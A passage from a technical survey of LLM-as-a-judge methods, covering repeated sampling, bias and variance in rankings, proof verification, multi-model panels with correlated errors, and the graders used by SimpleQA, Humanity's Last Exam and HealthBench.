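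When Wang and colleagues replaced their 9-point scale with a 99-point one, GPT-4o's most likely scores (the mode) still tied on 20% of pairs, while ties between medians fell from 17% to 9%. The median is therefore a better option than the mode for people who need whole-number scores.

Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty from the mean when much of the probability lay on lower scores. This raised accuracy on separate scores from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama, so the penalty is hardly worth adding.

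When the four judges scored answers separately, not having them write an explanation first raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 with the mode. But Llama was nearly 6 points worse at naming the better answer without an explanation, even with the mean. The explanations were brief and came from older models, so the result doesn't show that long reasoning makes a judge worse.

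Once a judge has written an explanation, the probabilities it assigns to each score are conditional on that explanation. A different explanation might have led to a different score, so averaging over explanations requires running the judge again.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested repeated grading with judges that mostly reasoned at length. Experts took correct solutions from the 2025 US olympiad, inserted errors and marked the 48 results from 0 to 7. Each judge then marked every solution 16 times, using a reference solution and a marking scheme. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more heavily. On average, the most common of the 16 marks agreed with the experts about 5% better than a single mark did, and 2% better than the rounded mean.

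For awarding a mark, the mode was slightly better than the mean. Rounding removes the fine differences that make the mean good at breaking ties, and the mean can also produce a mark that no run gave. If ten runs give a proof 7 and six give it 1, the rounded mean is 5. With only 48 solutions, though, a difference of 2% could easily be due to chance.

Asking a judge sixteen times also did little to correct marks that were too high. The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts and its average error in marks, where a positive number means its marks were too high on average.

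| Judge | Agreement: one run | Agreement: most common of 16 | Average error: one run | Average error: most common of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | 0.64 | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | +2.24 | +2.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.45 | +1.35 | +1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.30 | +1.73 | +1.81 |

Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. The researchers ran the judges at temperature 0.1, which makes repeated runs very similar, so voting over them changes little. A higher temperature might have improved agreement, but it wouldn't correct a judge that scores two marks too high.

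### Splitting ranking error into bias and variance

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a judge's error can be removed by asking it repeatedly. The measure compares the judge's scores for one right and one wrong answer to the same question. Z is 1 if the wrong answer scores at least as high as the right one, and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that Z is 1.

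Because Z is always 0 or 1, Z² equals Z, so the average of Z² is also p. A variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, which here is p − p², or p(1 − p). Rearranging gives

p = p² + p(1 − p).

The ranking error is the average of p over all pairs of a right and a wrong answer. It is the sum of the squared bias, which is the average of p², and the variance, which is the average of p(1 − p). Variance is high when the order of two answers keeps changing between runs, and bias is high when the wrong answer usually comes out ahead.

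| p | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |

Ties count as full errors here, although a coin toss would resolve half of them correctly. If a judge gives both answers 10 out of 10 every time, p is 1 and the whole error is bias.

Averaging more scores changes p. Suppose that repeated scores for an answer follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the right answer's mean score is one point higher than the wrong answer's in 90% of pairs and one point lower in the other 10%.

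| Scores averaged per answer | Squared bias | Variance | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 23% | 39% |
| 5 | 10% | 17% | 27% |
| 25 | 9% | 4% | 13% |
| no limit | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Bias falls at first because, when the judge's average preference is right, steadier scores lead to fewer accidental mistakes. It then levels off because the average preference is wrong on a tenth of the pairs, and steadier scores make the wrong order more certain for those pairs. More repetitions therefore cannot bring the error below 10%.

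Real judges followed this pattern. Buvanesh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B each write 128 attempts at every problem from a maths contest, a programming benchmark and a set of puzzles, then judge their own attempts. Going from 10 rounds of scoring to 20 cut the variance by 19% to 28% but changed the squared bias by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. By extending the fitted curves, the researchers estimate that its share would reach 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds.

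The variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of rounds. This is much slower than the exponential fall in the error of a majority vote on a single easy item, probably because pairs of answers with nearly equal scores account for most of the variance. After M rounds, the order of two answers is still uncertain only if their average scores differ by less than about s/√M, where s is the noise in one score. If these differences are spread evenly near zero, quadrupling the number of rounds halves the number of uncertain pairs.

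Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, had the same problem when it judged eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a newer version of the command-line benchmark. With more rounds, its variance kept falling but its bias levelled off. Its picks ended up about 9 points less accurate than a perfect judge's.

### Scoring answers in small random groups

Buvanesh and colleagues reduced the bias by showing the judge several answers at once. Their method, SCORPIO, shuffles the attempts and splits them into groups of four, and the judge scores all four in one call. SCORPIO then reshuffles the attempts and repeats, and each attempt's final score is its average over the rounds. With 128 attempts, a round takes 32 calls instead of 128.

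They compared this with averaging repeated scores of single answers, and with the tournament of Singh and colleagues. Singh and colleagues had used only one round of single-answer scores in their own experiments. In this comparison, all three methods had the same judging budget, up to the cost of three such rounds.

On maths and puzzles, the random groups were 2 to 7 points more accurate at their best than the stronger of the other two methods. On programming, all three reached about the same accuracy, so showing the judge several programs at once improved little on the best result from scoring single programs repeatedly, though it sometimes took less computation.

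One maths problem shows how a group can correct a bias. It gives three equations in the positive numbers x, y and z and asks for the smallest possible xyz, which is 1/576. Many attempts assumed all three numbers were greater than 1, so they missed the solution with smaller numbers and answered 576. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 attempts, 67 gave the same wrong answer and 45 were right, so taking the most common answer fails.

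GPT-OSS-20B scored one of the wrong attempts 20 times without other attempts beside it, and gave it 10 out of 10 in 19 of them. When it scored the same attempt in random groups of four, it gave it 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 runs. In one of those runs, the judge compared answers of 576 and 1/576 to see which was smaller, and found the mistaken assumption.

A random group that includes this attempt has a 73% chance of including at least one of the 45 correct ones. If only two of the 128 attempts had been correct, the chance would have been about 5%. The method should therefore help least on problems where the model is almost always wrong.

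Larger groups of eight reduced variance faster at the same cost, but they increased GPT-OSS-20B's bias on programming problems, perhaps because comparing eight programs in one prompt is harder than comparing fewer.

The choice of opponents also affects variance and bias. Singh and colleagues' tournament pairs attempts with similar scores, which lowered the variance more slowly than random pairing did. On the programming problems, though, the tournament had less bias than random groups of four. Close opponents are harder to rank consistently, but comparing them may draw attention to the differences that decide which one is right.

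### Proofs and decisive rejections

Huang and colleagues' strict rule, that any rejection is final, worked best when the judge changed what it looked at between checks. The judge first reads the whole proof. If it finds no error, it concentrates on each half, then on each quarter, and so on, stopping when it finds one. Three levels take at most seven checks. On 1,000 olympiad proofs, this raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% with one ordinary check to 82%. The share of proofs labeled sound that it passed fell from 92% to 85%, although some of those proofs contained real errors that the annotators had missed.

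Huang and colleagues also used the checks to guide problem-solving. Gemini 3 Pro wrote solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and revised them whenever a check found an error. The solutions earned 13 marks out of 42 without checking, 17 with 12 repeated checks of the whole proof, and 22 with checks that divided the proof into parts. The divided checks also used about a quarter fewer tokens than the repeated ones. One run on six problems is little evidence, but it suggests that reading each part closely is a better use of calls than rereading the whole proof.

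The strict rule is risky when valid proofs are rare and rejecting one is a serious loss. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore limited false rejections and measured how many wrong proofs a judge could catch within that limit, which is 5% in the table. In the last column, the judge lists possible errors and then votes on whether each one is real and fatal.

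| Judge | Proofs | Wrong proofs caught: one verdict | 16 votes | Errors listed, then checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Putnam contest | 0% | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Hard2Verify (recent contests) | 54.4% | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | FirstProof (research problems) | 0% | 35.9% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Putnam contest | 0% | 58.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Hard2Verify (recent contests) | 66.3% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
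| GPT-5-mini | FirstProof (research problems) | 0% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

The zeros arise because a single verdict rejected more than 5% of the valid proofs in those sets, so the only way to stay within the limit was to pass every proof, whatever errors the judges found. The strict rule would have rejected at least as many valid proofs as a single verdict, so it would have failed there too. With 16 votes, one can require more rejections before discarding a proof.

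Taking several votes from the same judge provides an adjustable cut-off, but it doesn't make the judge better at finding errors. As Nie and colleagues added votes, the share of wrong proofs caught rose and then levelled off under every limit they tried.

The number of proofs an expert has to read for each valid one found is

1 + (1 − v)(1 − c) / (v(1 − f)),

where v is the share of proofs that are valid, c the share of wrong proofs caught, and f the share of valid proofs rejected. Suppose that 5% of proofs are valid. An expert who reads everything gets through 20 proofs for each valid one. With GPT-OSS-120B's figures for the Putnam proofs and a false rejection rate of 5%, the number falls to 13.3 with 16 votes and 6.9 when the judge lists errors and then checks them.

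These results depend on a few valid proofs. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the Putnam set has 50 valid proofs, Hard2Verify 37 and FirstProof 35. A 5% limit on false rejections therefore allows two in the Putnam set and one in each of the others. Nie and colleagues also chose each cut-off using the labels of the proofs they were testing. In ordinary use, users would have to set the cut-off using other proofs, and the false rejection rate might be higher.

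Listing errors first makes the votes more accurate because it's easier to decide whether a particular step is wrong than to search a whole proof for a wrong step. On the FirstProof problems, GPT-OSS-120B's votes scored 0.68 at separating bad items from good ones for whole proofs and 0.90 for individual errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Ospanov and colleagues narrowed the question differently, by having the judge write a case for each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair each case is. A program directs more of the ratings to the marks that look most promising. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its average overmarking from about 1.4 marks to 0.3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best judge at the start, improved only from 0.64 to 0.66. The method also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which new research doesn't have.

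Proofs that the strict rule rejects over a single objection are worth checking. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes a system that reviews each proof eight times and rejects it after any objection. The plan for human checks includes a separate sample of proofs with seven approvals, because one mistaken objection could have caused the rejection.

### How many repetitions to buy

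Most of the benefit can come from a few well-placed calls. In a test by Landesberg on 500 questions, averaging five scores per answer instead of using one raised the judge's accuracy at picking the best of four from 48.4% to 51.4%. That is 15 more questions, for five times as many calls. Landesberg then simulated a cheaper rule on the same scores:

1. Score each of the four answers once.
2. If the best score leads by at least 10 points out of 100, pick that answer.
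3. Otherwise, rescore only the top two, up to three scores each, until one leads by that much.

| Method | Calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One score each | 4 | 48.4% |
| Rescore the top two | 7.7 | 51.0% |
| Five scores each | 20 | 51.4% |

The rule that used fewer calls kept 87% of the improvement with 23% of the extra calls. Stopping early contributed little to this reduction, because the rule averaged 7.7 calls out of a maximum of eight (four first scores, plus two more for each of the top two answers). A simpler rule that always rescored each of the top two answers twice would have used nearly the same number of calls.

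For yes/no verdicts, stopping a majority vote as soon as it is decided saves calls without changing the result. A vote of 11 is decided once six verdicts agree. This takes six calls if the judge always gives the same verdict and about 9.3 on average if yes and no are equally likely.

Repeated scores can also help identify which questions are worth checking. In Landesberg's test, the spread of the five scores had a correlation of 0.26 with how much looking up the reference labels would have improved the choice. The gap between the top two single scores had almost no correlation with that improvement, because nearly every question had a tie for first place. Asking the judge for a 95% interval with its score worked just as well as using the spread of five scores, and needed only one call per answer. The intervals were too narrow (they contained the right value 74% of the time), but a wide one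 was still a sign that the question was worth checking.

Early repetitions help more when a bad score can't be undone later. Buvanesh and colleagues also used scores to drop weak attempts while the model was still writing them. Scoring each unfinished attempt up to three times instead of once raised the accuracy of the final answers by 2 to 6 points.

When most of the remaining error is bias, a better judge is a better use of money than more rounds. After 20 rounds of judging its own programs, Qwen3.5-4B had a ranking error of 0.23, of which about 0.18 was bias, so further rounds could have removed only about 0.05. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the error after 20 rounds was 0.13, and the share of problems with a correct final pick rose from 57.0% to 71.6%. GPT-OSS-20B also cost less per token at the prices the researchers used.

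## Votes from different prompts and different models

Errors that persist across repeated verdicts can come from the wording of the prompt, from the model's biases, or from the answer itself, which may contain a flaw that nearly every model misses. Varying the wording between votes should average out the errors specific to each wording, and varying the model should do the same for each model. Neither can correct a grading error that every model makes under every wording, so combining votes from different prompts and models helps less when such errors are common.

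### Repeated votes from one model

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* sampled up to five votes from the same model on each of the 419 answer pairs in LLMBar. The errors in repeated votes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula for effective votes, five votes from a Qwen3 model count as at most 1.05 independent votes, and five from a MiniMax model as at most 1.37.

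The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, picked the better answer 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The rise from one vote to five amounts to eight pairs and may be chance. Because this judge is right less than half the time, five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to 43%.

The same researchers also built juries from different models, all with the same prompt. These juries were less accurate than they would have been if the models' votes had been independent.

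### Nine models from seven families

Kohli measured how much models from different companies share mistakes. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. In two of the three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first is "A man plays guitar on a stage" and the second is "A man is performing for an audience", people might reasonably split between "follows" and "neither". In the third dataset, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more likely of two explanations for what happened between two events.

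Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as the right answer. The panel also judged 1,000 answer pairs from RewardBench.

| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Best member | Panel majority | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
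| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel got two more items right than its best member, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the other three datasets, the best member was more accurate than the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on about one item in 25,000. When all nine gave the same label, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the majority label on the other items. With independent errors, a unanimous label would almost never have been wrong.

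Some of these "errors" are questionable because the human labels were divided. At least 80% of people chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. On 22 of the 51 items that every model missed, fewer than half of the people chose the label counted as correct. But divided labels can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 clear items.

Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item and treated them as a panel. These panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset, which is far more than the models' votes were worth. Random draws from one item's labels are independent of each other, so the drop from ten comes from disagreement among the labels rather than from shared habits.

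In all four tasks, the judge chooses from two or three fixed options. Kohli's figures don't cover marking a long proof, which may produce a different pattern of errors.

### Adding companies, models and weights

Choosing models from different companies helped little. On MNLI, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.44 when they came from the same company and 0.39 when they came from different ones. The three most correlated pairs were all models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A panel of the best model from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, slightly less than the average seven-model panel.

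More and newer models didn't help much either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* repeated the language-inference tests with 32 models from ten companies, most of them released in 2026. By the same formula, the 32 models together were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes.

A panel of ten open-weight judges did somewhat better in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), with 3.51 effective votes and an average error correlation of 0.21. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't eliminate the judges' shared errors. Treating ten such votes on each of 100 answer pairs as 1,000 independent observations would understate the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85.

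Judges may make the same errors because they read the same instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that when a criterion's text points clearly to one answer, every judge gives that answer, and they all miss the human label when it differs. In five errors on coherence, for example, all five judges chose the top level while the human label was one level lower.

Weighting the votes can't do much to correct mistakes that nearly all the judges make. Kohli tried the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes without using known labels. It lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on MNLI and raised it by 0.8 on AlphaNLI. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy changed the result by at most 0.2 points. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with correlated errors, raised accuracy by 1.4 points on RewardBench but lowered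 it by 2.5 on AlphaNLI. None of the three matched the best single judge on SNLI, AlphaNLI or RewardBench.

### Changing the wording

Kohli also reran the MNLI test with different prompts. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the panel at about 2.2 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason first reduced it to 1.94, and the majority's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. The reruns show that the original wording didn't cause the shared errors. But all nine judges had the same prompt in each run, so the reruns don't show what happens when votes from different wordings are combined.

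*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* comes closer to that test. The researchers reordered the answer options for one judge at a time and left the rest of the panel unchanged. In random panels of ten, this barely changed how diverse the errors were. When a judge switched labels on MNLI or SNLI, about nine times in ten it switched to whichever of the other two labels more people had chosen. The new verdicts were therefore far from random, and other judges probably tended to choose the same labels.

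Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) studied the wording of judge prompts in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took existing prompts, had a model write four paraphrases of each, and had people check the paraphrases. In one paraphrase, the question of whether a response is "understandable" became whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend".

When judges scored correctness from 1 to 5, each judge's agreement with itself across the five wordings averaged 0.47, measured by a version of kappa for several raters. It ranged from 0.20 for a Qwen3 model to 0.85 for GPT-OSS-120B. Agreement across five runs of one wording was 0.89 at a temperature near zero and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. Rewording therefore changes scores about as much as sampling at 0.7 does, but that alone is not evidence that rewording makes errors more independent than sampling does.

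Subasic and colleagues then combined the five scores and correlated the results with human ratings. They compared four rules:

- majority: take the most common score
- average: take the mean
- plurality: take the most common score if at least three wordings agree on it, and otherwise drop the item
- plurality with fallback: as above, but use the mean instead of dropping the item

| Dataset | Original wording alone | Majority | Average | Plurality | Plurality with fallback |
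|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPHELD (overlap with a reference) | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat (dialogue) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena (open-ended answers) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues recommend plurality, which has the highest correlations, but its figures cover fewer items. Across their tasks with more than two possible scores, three or more wordings agreed only 59% of the time. The remaining items are those on which the judge was most consistent, and are probably easier to score. Among the rules that keep every item, the plain average did best on two of the three datasets.

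Averaging five wordings also beat the original wording alone on all three datasets. Subasic and colleagues didn't test five samples from a single wording, so they acknowledge that this gain may come from judging each item five times. Some of it may also come from the finer scale of averaged scores. They report that combining wordings gave more reliable results than combining models, but a single model can be consistent across wordings because it repeats the same mistakes.

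Using several prompt wordings does protect against an unlucky one. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models by the correctness of their answers to a set of factual questions, using each wording in turn. Switching wordings changed a model's rank 43% of the time, which repeating a single wording would not have revealed.

### Panels of small models

A study with a more favourable result made panels popular. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) replaced GPT-4 with three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each gave a yes/no verdict on whether an answer matched a reference, and the majority decided. The table shows agreement with human verdicts, measured by kappa. The average-member column is calculated from the three members' figures.

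| Questions from | GPT-4 | Average member | Best member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel agreed with people much more often than GPT-4 did on Natural Questions, and it cost at least seven times less to run. But GPT-4 was a weak baseline there, since every member of the panel also agreed with people more often than it did. This was partly due to the prompt, and telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel's kappa was higher than its best member's by 0.014 and 0.004 on two datasets and lower by 0.006 on the third.

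The panel had a clearer advantage in treating different models evenly. On one set of questions, every judge was most generous, relative to human graders, to answers from its own model. A panel dilutes that favouritism because only one of its three judges has it. On harder HotpotQA questions, the gap between reported and human-measured accuracy varied less across models for the panel (a standard deviation of 2.2 points) than for any single judge (6.1 for GPT-3.5). This consistency matters for leaderboards because they rank models against each other.

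When answers are easy to grade, a panel of models rarely changes a single judge's verdict. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) had three open-weight models check 10,000 answers to exam questions, and all three agreed on 97.7% of them. With yes/no verdicts, each disagreement has one dissenter, so a majority vote would overrule the average judge on less than 1% of answers.

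### Judges that differ in strictness

A vote can also even out differences in strictness. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) asks professional questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Experts broke each reference answer into separate claims, about 45 per question. Three models judge whether an answer states each claim, and the majority verdict counts. As judges, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the claims, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%. The choice of a single judge could therefore have changed the average reported score by about 22 points.

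Claude and GPT-5.4 disagreed on 11.1% of claims, GPT-5.4 and Gemini on 14.0%, and Claude and Gemini on 22.0%. Whenever the three judges don't all agree, exactly one is outvoted, so these figures imply that GPT-5.4 was outvoted on about 2% of claims, Claude on about 10% and Gemini on about 12%. The majority must have passed about 54% of claims, almost the same share as GPT-5.4 did.

When three judges differ mainly in strictness, a majority vote tends to match the middle judge's verdict. It always does if the lenient judge passes everything the middle one passes, and the middle one passes everything the strict one passes. Shaik and colleagues argue for keeping all three judges because every pair leaves at least 11% of claims tied. Yet GPT-5.4 alone would have given the panel's verdict on about 98% of claims, with roughly a third of the calls. Nobody could have known that before running all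 three, and the vote did protect the benchmark from an unusually strict or lenient judge. The study didn't show which level of strictness was right, because it measured the judges' agreement with each other and not with people.

### Better than the average member, rarely better than the best

The favourable and unfavourable results are consistent when each panel is compared with both its average member and its best one. The average below for Kohli's panel comes from the nine published error rates.

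| Panel and dataset | Average member | Best member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges, MNLI | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| 32 judges, MNLI | 66.0% | 72.0% | 68.6% |
| 32 judges, SNLI | 81.2% | 85.3% | 86.5% |
| 32 judges, AlphaNLI | 90.6% | 93.5% | 93.0% |

In each row, the panel beats its average member by 2 to 6 points. Its results range from 3.4 points worse than its best member to 1.2 points better.

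A panel can be less accurate than its best judge when the other judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose one judge is right with probability p and two weaker judges are each right with probability q. The majority vote differs from the best judge's verdict only when both of the others oppose it. If all errors are independent, the vote corrects a mistake by the best judge with probability (1 − p)q² and introduces one with probability p(1 − q)². With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, these probabilities are 6.4% and 3.6%, so the panel is right 92.8% of the time. If the two weaker judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, both are wrong 12% of the time rather than 4%, and the panel's accuracy falls to 86.4%, below the best judge's 90%.

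Voting among weaker judges can fail to match one strong judge. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, tested panels of large models other than GPT-4o on a Korean benchmark. Adding members improved accuracy only slightly, and the panels remained less accurate than GPT-4o alone, both when scoring single answers and when comparing pairs.

Debate between judges may have a similar limit. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 debated each LLMBar pair for up to three rounds. Their final accuracy was 89.7%, while GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. The effect of the debate is uncertain because the software recorded unreadable first verdicts as votes for answer A and kept no count of how often this happened.

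The best judge can change with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of Kohli's nine judges on SNLI, but on MNLI it was right 68.3% of the time, nearly 4 points less than the panel. Among the 32 newer judges, Grok 4.6 came last on MNLI with 59.7% and first on AlphaNLI with 93.5%. Without labelled examples from the task, a panel is a reasonable protection against choosing a poor judge.

A small panel of judges chosen using labelled examples can be more accurate than either a single judge or a large panel. The majority vote of the five most accurate of the 32 judges had an accuracy of 73.3% on MNLI, 86.9% on SNLI and 93.8% on AlphaNLI, slightly above the best single judge on each dataset. Choosing the best single judge also requires labelled examples.

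The most accurate judges often make the same mistakes, so replacing one with a weaker judge can improve the majority vote. On SNLI, replacing the second and fourth most accurate judges with the ones ranked 21st and last raised the majority vote's accuracy by 1.5 points. The researchers found this panel by trying 3,645 combinations on the same 1,000 items, so some of the gain is probably luck.

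## Graders used in benchmarks and in training

The benchmarks SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench each normally use a single judge. The judge grades one answer at a time against a reference answer or a list of criteria that people wrote in advance.

### SimpleQA: correct, incorrect or not attempted

OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, wanted to know whether models recognize the limits of their knowledge, so their grader separates wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. It sees the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returns one of three grades:

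- correct: the answer contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it
- incorrect: the answer contradicts the reference, even in a hedged way
- not attempted: the answer leaves out some or all of the reference but doesn't contradict it

Much of the prompt consists of worked examples. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, "sasha and malia obama" is labeled correct, "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" incorrect, and "I don't know" not attempted. Numbers must match the reference to its last significant figure, so if the reference is 120k, 115k is correct and 113k is incorrect.

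With three grades, a benchmark can penalize wrong answers more than missing ones. Wei and colleagues combine the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, using their harmonic mean, the F-score:

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n),

where c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. They also suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. The last column of the table uses a penalty of one point.

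| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 | −7.2 |

GPT-4o has the higher F-score, but Claude does better under the penalty for wrong answers because it declined to answer about a third of the questions. The F-score also rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues warn that a guess with a better than even chance of being right always raises the expected F-score. The exact threshold is lower. It is half the model's current F-score, so GPT-4o would gain from any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right.

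Wei and colleagues checked the grader's accuracy only informally. They read 300 graded answers, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades. In another check, a person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers incorrect. Fifteen of the 56, more than a quarter, were correct.

The two checks are consistent. If the grader passed no wrong answers, 959 of the person's answers were right and the grader wrongly failed 15 of them, a false rejection rate of 1.6%. At the same rate, only about 1% of the answers it failed for GPT-4o would be right, because GPT-4o gave far more wrong answers.

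In *SimpleQA Verified*, Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) revised the grader and cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates and correcting or dropping questions with faulty references. To find weaknesses in the grading prompt, they graded each answer ten times at a high temperature and read the answers whose grades varied most. The grader often had trouble with extra information, approximate numbers and evasive replies. This method would not have revealed mistakes that the grader made every time.

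The new prompt tells the grader, GPT-4.1, to ignore extra information unless it contradicts the reference. If a model lists several candidate answers without committing to one, its response counts as not attempted. Many numerical references now include an acceptable range. For example, the reference for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282, with a range of 8,199 to 8,365, so the new grader passes an answer of 8,333 that the old one failed.

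Other researchers have changed the prompt again. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean version, found that the grader too often recorded irrelevant or garbled answers as not attempted, and added counterexamples to the prompt. *Cortex* (2026) uses a much shorter prompt that counts incomplete answers as incorrect, whereas the original prompt gives "not attempted" to an answer that names one of Obama's daughters and expresses uncertainty about the other. Scores from different versions of the prompt are therefore not strictly comparable, even on the same questions.

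### Humanity's Last Exam: matching a reference

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions in more than a hundred subjects. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest have a short, exact answer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, ask each model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The judge then fills in four fields:

1. the final answer, copied from the response, or "None" if there isn't one
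2. an explanation of whether it differs meaningfully from the reference answer
3. "yes" if the two match, allowing a small margin of error for numbers, and otherwise "no"
4. the confidence that the model stated

The prompt forbids the judge from solving the problem or arguing for a different answer. The judge is o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, which answered only 13.4% of the text-only questions correctly when it took the exam. If it tried to solve the problems, its own wrong answers could override correct reference answers.

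Matching an answer to the reference can still require some mathematics. In the paper's example, with x = π/n, the reference answer is cos x / (2(1 + cos x)) and the model's answer is cot x / (2 cot(x/2)). The judge uses a half-angle identity to show that these are equal.

Phan and colleagues describe audits of the questions and reference answers, but not of the judge's ability to match responses to those answers. In their final audit of 200 questions, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the reference answers. In biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. If every disagreement reflected a wrong reference answer, a perfect model would score about 85%. But some disagreements came from reviewers who didn't know a crucial fact, such as a result in a decades-old paper.

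The judge for Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, last updated in August 2025, is the same version of o3-mini. Scale AI warns that another judge or prompt could give slightly different results in borderline cases, such as when it is unclear how precise a number must be.

The age of the judge model may not matter much. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes a tool that turns existing exams into benchmarks, with the official answer and any published marking criteria in the judge's prompt. The choice of judge accounted for 0.2% of the variance in scores, and grading the same answers repeatedly made no measurable difference. Without the official answers, the judges' reliability fell sharply and scores rose. These results concern the judges' consistency, not their accuracy.

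### HealthBench: one verdict per criterion

A question about a patient's symptoms seldom has one right answer, so HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, divides the grading into many yes/no verdicts. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

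Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the negative ones describe errors or dangerous advice. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion. The score for a conversation is

points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available.

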